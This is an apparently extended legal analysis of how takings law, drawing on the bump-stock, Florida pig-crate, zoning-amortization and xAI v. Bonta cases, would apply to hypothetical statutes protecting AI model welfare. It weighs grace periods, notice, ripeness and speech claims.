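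### Can *McCutchen* be squared with *Palazzolo*?

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo* that passing a law does not by itself make it a background principle that binds later owners. Taranto treated a 1986 statute as binding on every bump stock made afterward. If the two decisions conflict, *Palazzolo* controls.

They are easier to reconcile if the limit depends on the object and not on when its owner bought it. Kennedy objected to limits that would bind new owners but not neighbors who had owned their property longer, and the machine-gun ban does not work that way. A gun lawfully registered before the ban keeps its status when it changes hands, and a new one is illegal no matter who has it. No bump-stock owner ever had a right that a sale or inheritance could end.

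Palazzolo also challenged the wetland restrictions themselves, whereas McCutchen did not challenge the ban on machine guns and disputed only whether the government should pay him when it applied the ban to him.

Neither point fully removes the conflict. Suppose a law let the state claim any computer built after next year. Every computer it covered would be newer than the law, and every owner would be in the same position, yet Kennedy refused to allow this sort of power. The growers in *Horne* won even though the raisin program was older than each crop it covered. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a 1935 Minnesota statute let counties keep the surplus when they sold a home for unpaid taxes. The Supreme Court still held that the homeowner had a property right in the surplus, relying on a much longer legal history and on the practice of other states.

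The safest reading of *McCutchen* is therefore that it covers specific bans that apply to everyone and whose validity nobody disputes. That reading also at least partly explains *Horne*, because the raisin program let officials decide each year how much of their crop the growers had to give up, without forbidding anyone to own raisins. A broader reading, in which any statute limits title to whatever people make after it passes, would be hard to defend after *Palazzolo*.

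### A ban on mistreating systems that meet welfare criteria

Suppose that in 2027 a legislature bans the mistreatment of any AI system that meets a list of welfare criteria, and authorizes an agency to decide which systems qualify. A company trains a model in 2029. In 2031 the agency finds that the model meets the criteria and orders the company to stop using it for certain work. The government would argue that the company never had a right to use the model that way, so the company has lost nothing it owned.

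Under a conditional rule, by contrast, the company could lawfully have done as it liked with the model in 2030, which makes it harder to say that its title was limited all along. The government could answer that the title was always subject to a future finding, much as Taranto said of future interpretations, but he was discussing a ban already in force. A conditional rule looks more like the petition process in *Appolo Fuels*, which counted against that company's expectations but did not eliminate its property right. Which argument the government can use could therefore depend on the statute's wording.

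A ban that applies from the start also creates a problem, as Smith's 2025 ruling shows. If the agency says in 2031 that the model met the criteria all along, the company may have been breaking the law since 2029 without knowing it. But if the agency says only future conduct is illegal, a court may decide the finding created a new duty. The machine-gun law suggests a partial solution, because its criminal penalties apply only to people who knowingly violate it. A welfare statute could likewise make mistreatment unlawful from 2027 but punish a company only for what it does after learning of the finding.

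The criteria would also have to be specific. An engineer can examine a rifle to see what happens when someone pulls the trigger, but no accepted test shows whether a model can suffer. A court might read a ban on mistreating "sentient systems" as a broad goal that the agency must work out for itself, as in *Preseault*. A list of architectural features and test results would be closer to the machine-gun definition, but a precise list can be too narrow. ATF lost in *Cargill* because bump stocks did not fit the words Congress had chosen. Developers could similarly change a model just enough to fall outside the list, even if the change made no difference to its welfare.

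The title argument fits bans on cruel uses better than duties to preserve a model or keep it running. Taranto cited a Supreme Court decision about the pay of jailed witnesses, which held that the government need not pay people to perform a public duty they already owe. A government could make the same argument for a duty to store weights. But a law that makes owners provide something is further from a ban on possession, and a court that doubted *McCutchen* would probably resist extending it that far.

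The argument would not apply to models trained before 2027. Taranto distinguished a Maryland ban on bump stocks because the state had passed it after the owners bought theirs. Congress avoided this problem in 1986 by exempting machine guns that people already owned. Smith notes that it did so partly to avoid paying a lot of compensation. A legislature could similarly exempt existing AI models, but that would leave those models without protection.

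If an agency reassured a company in 2029 that a model did not meet the criteria, it would also want to say in the same letter that the answer could change, as ATF did in its handbook.

The bump-stock litigation also shows how much a company could lose through a mistaken finding. The ban lasted from March 2019 until June 2024, and Slide Fire has since gone back to selling bump stocks. An AI developer that won its case after five years, however, would get back a model few customers still wanted, and it could then ask the government to pay for the lost value.

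## Florida's pig-crate ban: six years of warning before the rule took effect

In 2002, Florida voters amended the state constitution to ban gestation crates, enclosures so small that a pregnant sow can't turn around. The ban took effect on November 5, 2008, so pig farmers had six years to prepare, compared with the roughly three months bump-stock owners had to destroy their devices or hand them in. Stephen Basford, who had built his farm around the crates, sued the state and won $505,000 plus interest.

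An AI welfare rule would resemble this ban more than anything in the earlier cases, because the ban protected animals for their own sake by limiting what their owners could do with them. It also shows that a long delay may not help a government much when the owner has already spent the money.

### Basford's barns

Basford raised about 6,000 pigs a year, according to *A pig in a poke* (Keller, 2014). He was reportedly one of two farmers in Florida using gestation crates when the amendment passed. He closed the business in 2003, saying he could not compete without crates against producers who still had them, and began growing hay. The legislature twice passed bills to pay him, but the governor vetoed both. He sold the crates and some other equipment for salvage and sued in January 2010.

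The trial court applied the Penn Central test. It found no total loss, since the land still earned income from crops. But it also found that the farm buildings had lost much of their market value and that the ban had interfered with Basford's reasonable investment-backed expectations. The court found a taking even though it accepted that the amendment was meant to prevent a public harm.

The ban covered only the crates, yet the court made the state pay for the other barns, the wells and the feed mill because they were "functionally integrated" with the crates. It valued them as of November 2008 and subtracted their salvage value. Basford got nothing for lost profits or for his losses from selling his breeding stock.

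In *State of Florida v. Stephen D. Basford d/b/a Basford Farms* (2013), two of three judges on Florida's First District Court of Appeal upheld the award. The state argued that Basford had lost little because he could still farm the land. Chief Judge Lewis replied that Basford had never claimed to have lost the land, and that buildings and equipment are also property. Basford had testified that the barns were useless for anything except pigs, partly because their eaves were too low, and that converting them to raise pigs in open pens would cost $600,000. The state offered no evidence to contradict him.

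Judge Padovano, dissenting, thought *Penn Central* required the court to measure the loss against the whole 318-acre farm, of which the pig operation occupied four acres. Judge Wolf, who joined the majority, compared the ban to telling a farmer that he may keep his tractor but never turn it on. Wolf saw no practical difference between that and seizing the tractor. An AI developer could make the same argument against a rule that let it keep a model's weights but not run them.

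The decision is a fairly weak precedent. Lewis wrote that it should "in no way be viewed as an expansion of rights" and that it rested on the record and on the arguments the state had chosen to make. Wolf doubted that the barns were useless and would have denied compensation without the finding that they were. Florida courts also describe their standard as a substantial loss of economic use *or* of reasonable expectations, so an owner may not need to show both. Still, the legislature approved a $1.15 million settlement in 2014, according to Keller. Better Farming's *Florida ordered to compensate pig farmer* (2013) reports that Florida was the first state to ban the crates and the first that a court ordered to compensate a farmer for doing so, and that eight other states had slightly different bans.

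### What the court made of the delay

The appeals court discussed the six-year delay only when deciding whether Basford had sued within Florida's four-year limit. The state argued that any taking had happened in 2002, when the amendment passed, or in 2003, when he closed the farm, so his 2010 lawsuit was too late. The court disagreed because nobody could enforce the ban before November 2008. It cited an Illinois decision about billboards, in which a seven-year grace period had also postponed the deadline for suing.

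The delay therefore helped Basford, who had until 2012 to challenge a rule that voters had approved ten years earlier. A legislature that postpones an AI welfare duty may also postpone the lawsuits challenging it.

The court did not say that the warning left Basford's expectations unchanged, and the state doesn't seem to have argued that the warning changed them. That argument would have been hard to make because Basford had built the barns before the vote. Learning in 2002 that he would have to stop using the crates in 2008 could not alter what he had expected when he paid for the buildings. A farmer who built a crate barn in 2004 would have had a much weaker claim, because he would have known about the ban and its starting date before he spent anything.

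A better argument for the state would have been that crates remained legal until November 2008, so Basford could have kept using his barns for five more years and earned back more of their cost. The state did call his decision to close voluntary, but only to argue that he had sued too late. The trial court's formula for the award did not deduct the income he gave up by closing early. In zoning cases, by contrast, many courts treat extra years of use as a substitute for payment.

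### Grace periods in zoning law

When a town changes its zoning, some existing businesses no longer fit the rules. Lawyers call these nonconforming uses. Towns usually let them continue, but this can be unfair to newcomers. Owens (1991), of the University of North Carolina's School of Government, gives the example of a new shop that may only put up a small sign while its older competitors keep their large ones.

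Amortization is a compromise in which the owner may continue the old use long enough to recover much of the investment, then has to stop. The town pays nothing because, in theory, the owner has already recovered the value of the use. Collins, writing in a Washington University law journal, says that only the United States has used this technique.

New York courts presume that a grace period is valid, as the state's Appellate Division explained in *Suffolk Asphalt Supply, Inc. v Board of Trustees* (2009). An asphalt plant had operated in the village of Westhampton Beach since 1945. In 2000 the village ordered it to close within one year, or up to five with an extension. The owner, who had bought the plant in 1994, argued that this was too short. To defeat a grace period, an owner must show a loss so substantial that it outweighs the public benefit. The period need not be long enough for the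 owner to recover the whole investment, but it must not be so short that the owner loses a substantial part of it. Larger investments usually call for longer periods, and structures usually call for longer periods than mere uses of land.

The owner had not shown how much it had invested, so the dispute continued. According to FindLaw's *Suffolk Asphalt Supply, Inc. v. Board of Trustees*, the owner later argued that it could not have recovered its investment by 2005, because the plant had lost money in six of the previous ten years. In 2016 Judge Elizabeth Emerson also counted the years after 2005, since the plant had stayed open during the lawsuit. She let the owner include reasonable legal costs in its investment. Other relevant facts included how long the investment would last, how much of it the owner had already recovered and what it would cost to move the plant. It could also matter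 whether the owner had fully depreciated the property for tax purposes, but that would not settle the question.

Pennsylvania rejects amortization entirely. In May 1985 a company opened an adult bookstore in Moon Township. Four days later the township announced that it would restrict such businesses, and by the end of the month it had given the store 90 days to comply. In *PA Northwestern Distributors, Inc. v. Zoning Hearing Board* (1991), four of the seven justices of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that forcing a lawful existing use to end after a grace period always violates the state constitution, however long the period.

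Justice Larsen's main reason was that a lawful existing use is a property right, which the government may end without paying only if the use is a nuisance or the owner has abandoned it. He quoted a Missouri court that mocked the idea that a taking could go uncompensated as long as "the property was not too valuable and the taking was not too soon." He also worried that the threat of forced closure would discourage investment, and that a town could force people out of their homes the same way.

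The other three justices agreed that 90 days was too short, but would have allowed reasonable periods. Chief Justice Nix thought that enough time gives the owner "adequate notice", so the owner is not deprived of anything. He used "notice" to mean a warning given after the investment. Such a warning lets an owner plan an exit, but comes too late to affect the decision to invest. Larsen's opinion was about expectations formed when the owner invested, which is partly why the two justices disagreed.

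Utah's statutes expressly authorize amortization, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Advisory Opinion 162* (2015) says that it raises "grave concerns" under the Takings Clause. By contrast, Serkin (2009) argues in *Existing Uses and the Limits of Land Use Regulations* that neither the Takings Clause nor the Due Process Clause requires the strong protection that existing uses now receive. If he is right, a grace period for AI systems could be more generous than the federal Constitution requires, though a state constitution like Pennsylvania's might still require payment.

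### How long AI assets last

A grace period helps an owner only if it is long relative to the life of the asset. Barns can last for decades, and the asphalt plant in Westhampton Beach was still running after 70 years, but AI models lose their place in the market much faster.

The research group Epoch AI tracks which language model scores highest on an index that combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best private ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI.

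A model can keep earning money after it loses the lead, so its retirement date is a better guide to the end of its commercial life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, one year after its release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, after 14 months. Claude Opus 4.5 will follow in January 2027, also after about 14 months. Claude Opus 3 lasted 22 months. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after its release, but models removed from the app often remain available to software developers, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* explains.

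Data centers last longer, but much of the equipment inside them does not. Fortune (2026) reports that large cloud companies spread the cost of AI hardware over roughly five or six years, while a critic of this practice estimates the hardware's real economic life at about three. Epoch AI found that the median recent AI chip design was used to train the largest models for 3.9 years. A company filing on edgar.tools (2026) shows that servers and network equipment made up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure at the end of 2025, with the rest in data-center land, buildings and related assets.

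A welfare rule would threaten the data centers much less than the ban threatened Basford's barns. Basford won largely because his buildings had no other use. The Florida court contrasted his case with one from Washington State, where an elk rancher lost partly because his fences and well could serve other animals. A data center can run other models, so its owner's case would be more like the elk rancher's. The exception might be a rule so broad that it stopped the owner from running any profitable model.

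### What a delay can and cannot do

Delaying a ban reduces what the owner loses, which helps the government on economic impact, the first Penn Central factor. How much it helps depends on the asset. Suppose a barn would earn $50,000 a year for 30 years, and an AI model would earn $600 million in its first year, $200 million in its second and nothing afterward. The table shows how much of that income the owner would still lose if the ban began after different delays.

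| Delay before the ban | Barn income lost | Model income lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million (100%) | $800 million (100%) |
| 1 year | $1.45 million (97%) | $200 million (25%) |
| 2 years | $1.4 million (93%) | None |
| 6 years | $1.2 million (80%) | None |

In these figures, future income counts as much as income today. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the farmer's loss after a six-year delay would fall to about 59% of the total, which is still large.

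Recovering the cost of a model is harder than the table suggests. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its main model. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. A developer could therefore argue that even a grace period covering a model's whole commercial life would not repay the investment. The government could answer that competition caused the shortfall and that the ban had cost the developer nothing. Sevilla and colleagues also note that work on one model probably helps with the next, so a court would have trouble deciding how much of the $5 billion to attribute to GPT-5.

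No delay changes what an owner expected when investing, and Basford still had the same barns in 2008 that he had owned in 2002. With AI models, however, a delay of a few years can both reduce the loss and give developers notice. If a legislature passed a use ban in 2027 that took effect in 2030, most models on sale in 2027 would be out of commercial use before the ban began. Developers would have trained most of the replacements knowing when the ban would start, though some of the data and methods behind them would predate the law.

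Delaying a rule works best when the rule limits use. A duty to preserve a model's weights costs little while the model is in service, since the developer is keeping the weights anyway. The expense begins at retirement, so postponing the duty doesn't help the developer earn anything back, and it lets developers delete the models they retire in the meantime. Anthropic, though, has already committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term.

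A conditional rule is a poor substitute for a grace period because it has no fixed starting date. Developers would still earn money in the years before the finding, which would reduce their losses. But the duty might then begin immediately, while customers and contracts still depended on the model. The legislature could start a fixed grace period on the date of the finding. Nix considered 90 days too short for a bookstore to end its contracts and find other income. An AI developer may need less time, since Anthropic promises its customers only 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. But those customers can move to a newer Claude model, and a welfare rule might restrict that model too.

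## Lawsuits filed at once: coal operators in 1978 and xAI in 2025

Stephen Basford sued Florida more than seven years after voters banned his pig crates. Other owners sue much sooner, before anyone has enforced the new law against them. An early suit against an AI welfare rule could end in a damaging defeat for the legislature, but the history of the 1977 surface mining act suggests it need not. Coal operators challenged the act within fifteen months of its passage. They lost, and the act later served as notice against Appolo Fuels.

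### The coal operators' suit

The Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association sued in federal court in October 1978, along with 63 coal companies and four landowners. The state of Virginia and the town of Wise joined them. They argued that Congress had exceeded its power over commerce, intruded on the states' authority, denied the operators due process and taken their property without compensation.

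After a trial, a federal judge in Virginia accepted some of these arguments, including the takings argument. He objected to two parts of the act. The first required operators to restore steep slopes to roughly their original shape after mining, which he thought was physically and economically impossible on Virginia's hillsides. The second barred mining in certain places, such as near houses and public parks. In his view, these rules left owners with no use of their land.

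The Supreme Court reversed him unanimously in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Justice Thurgood Marshall found a "fatal deficiency" in the takings ruling, because neither the operators nor the judge had identified any property that the act had taken. That left only the question of whether the "mere enactment" of the statute was a taking, and Marshall held that it was not. The act set conditions for surface mining without banning it everywhere, and it did not stop owners from using their land in other ways. Operators could also ask the agency for exceptions to the steep-slope rule, which might have solved the problem without a court, but there was no sign that any of them had done so.

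Because this was a facial challenge, Marshall left operators free to argue later that applying the act to a particular property had taken it. Several eventually tried, including Rith and Appolo, and by then the statute counted against them. The section that the trial judge had struck down for barring mining in certain places also contained the petition process that closed Appolo's land. Appolo acquired its first large lease there eight years after the Supreme Court's decision, when nobody could reasonably have expected the courts to strike down the whole act. The failed lawsuit had probably made the statute better notice than it would have been without a challenge.

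The government did lose at trial, however, and needed more than a year to get that ruling overturned. A legislature defending an AI welfare rule could also lose at trial and then fail on appeal.

A developer that challenged a conditional rule on the day it passed would have an even weaker takings claim than the coal operators, whose duties under the act had already begun. In *Agins v. City of Tiburon* (1980), the Supreme Court treated ordinary changes in value while a government is deciding as "incidents of ownership", which do not require compensation. That would weaken any argument that the announcement alone had reduced the value of the developer's models because investors pay less for a system that the owner may someday be unable to delete.

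### A rent rule that nobody had used

*Pennell v. City of San Jose* (1988) is closer to a conditional rule because the disputed provision had no effect until an official chose to rely on it. San Jose let landlords raise rents by up to 8% a year. If a landlord wanted more and a tenant objected, a hearing officer decided what was reasonable after considering seven factors, including hardship to that tenant. Richard Pennell, who owned 109 rental units, and a landlords' association argued that the hardship factor would make landlords subsidize poor tenants.

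Chief Justice Rehnquist held that the takings claim was premature. Nothing in the record showed that a hearing officer had ever reduced a rent because of a tenant's hardship, and the ordinance did not require an officer to do so. The Court therefore couldn't tell what the provision would cost anyone.

In *Pennell*, Justice Scalia, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have decided the takings claim without waiting for an example. He thought that whenever the hardship factor made a difference, it would force a landlord to pay for a problem the landlord had not caused. An AI developer could similarly argue that a conditional ban on deletion would affect a model's owner in the same way, whichever model a scientific panel eventually chose. That argument won only two votes in *Pennell*, and it is weaker for AI because the cost of the ban would depend on the model. Preserving the weights of a small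 retired system costs much less than being unable to replace a leading one.

The majority found the takings claim premature but rejected the landlords' due process and equal protection claims on the merits. A court that postpones a takings claim may therefore still decide other constitutional challenges to the same law.

### What *Knick* changed

Ripeness used to have two requirements, both from *Williamson County*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An owner had to get a final decision about what the rule allowed on the property, then ask a state court for compensation. The second requirement often kept owners out of federal court permanently, because federal judges usually had to accept the state court's answer.

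The Supreme Court abolished the second requirement by five votes to four in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A Pennsylvania township required cemetery owners to admit the public during the day, and an officer said he had found old grave markers on Rose Mary Knick's farm. Chief Justice Roberts held that an owner has a federal claim as soon as the government takes property without paying for it, so Knick could go directly to federal court.

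The first requirement survived, but the Court described it as "relatively modest" in *Pakdel v. City and County of San Francisco* (2021), where it was enough that the city had clearly settled how its rule applied to the owners. An AI developer could not meet even this standard before a conditional rule was triggered, because no one would know whether the duty would ever apply to its model. Once an agency ordered the developer to preserve a specific model, the dispute would normally be definite enough.

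*Knick* is also less useful against a state than against a city or county, because federal courts generally can't award money against a state that has not agreed to be sued. An owner who objects to a state law can seek compensation in state court or ask a federal court to stop a state official from enforcing it. xAI chose the second option when it sued California's attorney general.

### Compensation instead of an injunction

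An injunction is a court order that forbids someone to do something, such as enforce a law. Courts usually refuse to grant one for a taking if the owner can get compensation afterward, because the Takings Clause allows the government to take property for public use as long as it pays. The Supreme Court lifted the order against the EPA in *Monsanto* for this reason. Roberts emphasized the rule in *Knick* to reassure governments that the decision would not lead federal courts to strike down their regulations.

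One exception is *PhRMA v. Williams* (2023), in which the Eighth Circuit considered a Minnesota law that required drug companies to give some patients free insulin. The companies could have sued for compensation in state court, but they would have had to sue again each time they supplied more insulin. The Eighth Circuit thought this remedy was inadequate, so it let them seek an injunction. A developer might compare the insulin law to a duty to keep running a model indefinitely, although one lawsuit could probably establish the cost of that duty.

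A legislature that loses a takings case can keep the rule and pay compensation, or repeal it and pay only for the time it was in force. A small state might not be able to afford to keep the rule. But a takings claim is unlikely to stop an AI welfare rule from taking effect, so a developer that wants to block the rule needs another argument.

### When the time to sue runs out

An owner can also sue too late. An owner seeking compensation from the United States must file in the Court of Federal Claims within six years. For a federal civil rights suit against a city or county, courts borrow the state's time limit for personal injury claims, which is two years in California.

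The start of this period depends on the kind of claim. The Ninth Circuit holds that the period for a facial takings claim starts when the law passes. It explained in *Levald v. City of Palm Desert* (1993), a dispute over mobile home rents, that the owner in such a case objects to the enactment itself, which does all its harm at once. The Federal Circuit reached a similar result in *Fallini v. United States* (1995). A 1971 law protecting wild horses prevented ranchers in Nevada from keeping the animals away from their water. The ranchers sued about two decades later and argued that each drink was a new taking. The court held that their claim arose when the statute passed, so they had sued too late.

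Early enactment may therefore start the limitations period for some claims against an AI welfare rule. Suppose Congress passes a conditional ban on deletion in 2027, a panel makes the required finding in 2031, and an agency orders a developer to preserve one of its models in 2032.

| What the developer says took its property | When the six years probably start | When they end |
|---|---|---|
| The passage of the statute | 2027 | 2033 |
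| The order to preserve the model | 2032 | 2038 |

The second claim might start in 2031 if the finding left no doubt that the ban covered that model. Either way, the developer could still bring the second claim after the first had expired. An amendment that imposed a new burden or a separate order about another model could also start a new period.

Even the first deadline is uncertain. The Florida appeals court in Basford's case counted the time limit from when the state could first enforce the ban, six years after the vote. The *Levald* rule also assumes that the property existed when the law passed. It would be strange to say that a statute took a model in 2027 if no one trained that model until 2030. A company founded after the law passed might cite *Corner Post* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 federal regulation because the six-year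 limit began when the regulation first injured the business. But that case was about whether a regulation was lawful, not about compensation.

The deadline for facial takings claims may not apply to other constitutional claims. In *Flynt v. Shewry* (2019), the Ninth Circuit allowed casino owners to challenge old California gambling laws because the state was still enforcing them. So a developer that let its facial takings claim expire might still argue that the rule restricted its speech.

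Starting the limitations period early therefore helps the government only a little, because the claims that expire first are the ones owners were least likely to win, and claims over specific models survive.

### xAI's suit against California

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) makes developers of publicly available generative AI systems post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether it contains personal information. The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers systems released since January 2022.

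xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on December 29, 2025. It posted a limited summary the next day and argued that the state might demand more. It made three constitutional claims: that the law took its trade secrets, that it compelled speech and that it was too vague to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries and did not sue, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

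xAI sued over AB 2013 only when it was about to have to comply, although it could have known about the bill for almost two years, since a legislator introduced it in January 2024. One case can't show how developers generally behave, but the approaching deadline seems to have mattered more than the announcement. A conditional AI welfare rule would have no such deadline until someone made the finding that triggers it, so announcing one may not provoke an immediate lawsuit.

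### What xAI could have expected

xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, when both state and federal law protected trade secrets. AB 2013 did not yet exist, even as a bill. xAI said it could not have foreseen losing the value of those secrets within months of releasing its first model. It also objected that the law reached back to 2022, and cited *Murr* for the principle that states do not have unlimited power to shape owners' expectations.

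This argument is stronger for some of xAI's models than for others. The company released four main versions of Grok before it sued, and the law's status changed between those releases.

| Model | Release | Status of AB 2013 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Pending in the legislature |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |
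| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |

A court that followed *Monsanto* might divide the claim by date. xAI would have a fairly good argument about Grok-1 and a poor one about Grok-4, which it released nine months after the governor signed the law. xAI could reply that it used the same data and cleaning methods for several models, so a summary for Grok-4 would reveal work it had done in 2023. In its motion, xAI does not distinguish between the models, perhaps because doing so would help the state.

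California's lawyers conceded that "generative AI is novel" but answered that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". xAI quotes them in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supports the drug makers' request for Supreme Court review of the Oregon pricing law. xAI told the justices that if California were right, no trade secret would be safe. It also argued that pesticide makers had kept valid expectations in *Monsanto* despite decades of regulation, but that is true only of the data Monsanto submitted under an express guarantee of secrecy.

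California's argument resembles Hattingh's point about young industries. If a court accepted the state's argument, early notice would add little, at least for disclosure rules.

The Supreme Court may settle part of this question. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether it should hear the Oregon case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the Court decides that highly regulated companies can still have protected expectations, specific notice would become more valuable. If it upholds the Ninth Circuit's approach, states could rely more on general awareness that regulation was likely.

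### Hattingh's argument for acting early

Hattingh argues for setting expectations while an industry is young. He thinks xAI described only half of the legal tradition. States have long protected trade secrets, but they have also required companies to reveal information that the public needs. California alone has disclosure rules for cleaning products, cookware, menstrual products and pesticides. No tradition protects general summaries of AI training data, because until recently no such information existed.

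He then argues that now is a good time to regulate because companies have not yet come to rely on secrecy. Once they plan their businesses around a legal expectation, changing the rules becomes harder. Sokhansanj similarly suggests that because AB 2013 applies to older models, xAI's claim could be stronger than it would be against a rule developers had known about in advance.

The argument also applies to welfare rules, with one adjustment. Legal silence is not a promise under *Monsanto*, so ten more years without a rule would not by themselves give developers a protected expectation that they may delete and retrain models freely. But developers would then have ten years of established practice, and owners in takings cases do best when a rule stops something they are already doing. An early law could keep developers from coming to rely as heavily on that practice.

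Hattingh's argument can also favor developers. If a court held in xAI's case that developers reasonably expect their methods to stay secret, that ruling would shape expectations, and later legislatures would have to regulate with it in place. An early rule lets courts decide early what developers may expect, and they may side with developers.

### The ruling and the appeal

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, he first held that xAI could sue because it had disclosed a little and plainly did not want to disclose more, and because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it.

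The takings claim failed because xAI had not shown that it owned the kind of trade secret the law would destroy. In its complaint, xAI described how datasets might give an AI company an advantage, but did not say that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. It acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but xAI had been too general, much like the coal operators who could not name the land they had lost.

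The argument about expectations therefore mattered little, because a court considers what a company expected to do with its property only after finding that it has property. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that Bernal also pointed to inverse condemnation, a suit for compensation after a taking, as an alternative if the law took something from xAI.

Being more specific is awkward for a company whose property is a secret, because it must describe the secret to a court without giving it away. Courts can make this manageable by sealing documents. An owner of model weights would find it easier, because it could identify the file and show what it had spent on training without revealing any of the weights. Its challenge to a ban on deletion might therefore get past the point where xAI failed, although the owner would still have to show a loss.

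xAI appealed on March 17, and the Ninth Circuit docketed the case as No. 26-1591, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. The company's opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and developers must still comply with the law.

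The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. Even if xAI loses, it can return to Bernal with better evidence about its datasets. If xAI wins on its speech claim, the Ninth Circuit may not need to say much about takings.

### Speech and vagueness claims

xAI did better on speech than on takings. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win, though an injunction requires more than that. A speech claim is also more dangerous to a legislature, because a court that accepts it can block the law and does not have to leave the company to seek compensation later.

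The main dispute is how strictly a court should examine the law. Governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech, roughly speech about a product or a sale. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech because the summaries help people choose between AI systems. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Popular AI reports that during the appeal, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

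The answer will affect some AI welfare rules much more than others, and a duty to publish evidence about whether a model can suffer would be an obvious target for a challenge. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, argues that courts should defer to disclosure rules that are "factual and uncontroversial", and compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. A dataset's origin is a matter of fact, but whether a model is sentient is among the most disputed questions in the field, so a law that made developers take a position on it would be harder to defend. Requiring only test results, without a conclusion, would be easier to defend than that.

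A limit on retraining might also raise a speech claim. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' output by exposing their training data. Bernal found nothing in AB 2013 to support this. But a rule against changing a model's dispositions would directly affect its answers, and a developer could argue that deciding how its product responds is expression. No court has settled the question. A duty to store a retired model's weights is much less vulnerable to a speech claim, because keeping a file does not require the owner to say anything.

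Vagueness is the other claim a developer could bring early. A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no standard for enforcing it. xAI complained that AB 2013 never defined "dataset". Bernal was not persuaded, partly because xAI used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He also thought it was too early to decide how the law applied to systems xAI had not said it operated.

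A welfare statute that protected "sentient" systems without defining them would be easier to attack, since researchers do not agree on how to recognize sentience. A developer that had published its own research on model welfare might get the same reply as xAI, that it seemed to understand the word well enough. But a developer can use the word in a research paper without knowing which models the law covers. The legislature could reduce the problem by having a panel name the covered systems before any duty began. A developer would then know when the law applied to it, even if it disagreed with the panel.

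### What a losing lawsuit can still gain

California defended AB 2013 by reading it narrowly. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the attorney general told the court the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets. xAI lost the motion, but it can now quote that statement if the state later demands more detail. In the bump-stock cases, Judge Smith held the government to a similar statement about whether its rule applied to past conduct.

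The same thing could weaken the notice in a conditional AI welfare rule. To defeat an early challenge, the state's lawyers would probably say that the trigger might never occur and that any duty would be light. Ten years later, a developer could quote them as evidence that it had reasonably expected little or no burden. The lawyers could avoid this by arguing only that the dispute is premature, without predicting what the panel will find or how the agency will apply the rule.

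An early lawsuit may also block part of a law and leave the rest in force. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit temporarily stopped California from making companies report indirect greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks. It let the state require reports on companies' own emissions and those from the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If a court did this to a welfare statute, the remaining provisions would still give developers notice, but developers could no longer be expected to plan around the blocked ones with much confidence.

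Whether a developer can sue early depends on what the statute requires at the start. xAI could sue because it was about to face a duty that the state might enforce. A statute that had no effect until a panel made a finding would give a developer little to challenge on any ground. Requiring registration or annual reports would give developers stronger notice, closer to what the mining act gave coal operators, but it would also impose an immediate duty that developers could challenge in court.

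A registration rule would be fairly easy to defend against a takings claim, since filling in a form costs little and need not reveal secrets. The legislature could also let developers mark material as confidential and keep it from the public. California's law on catastrophic AI risks, SB 53, already allows companies to remove trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj thinks reduces the risk of takings claims. But after *Monsanto*, the state might have to pay if it later broke a promise to keep material secret.

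A developer that sues also creates a record of what it knew. xAI has described AB 2013 in detail to two courts, so it could hardly claim that the law surprised it when it began training a model in 2026. It could still say that it expected to win, and investors can sometimes reasonably doubt that a law is valid. That argument would become difficult once the law had survived all appeals, as had happened for every coal company that bought a lease after 1981.

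## What AI developers have been told so far

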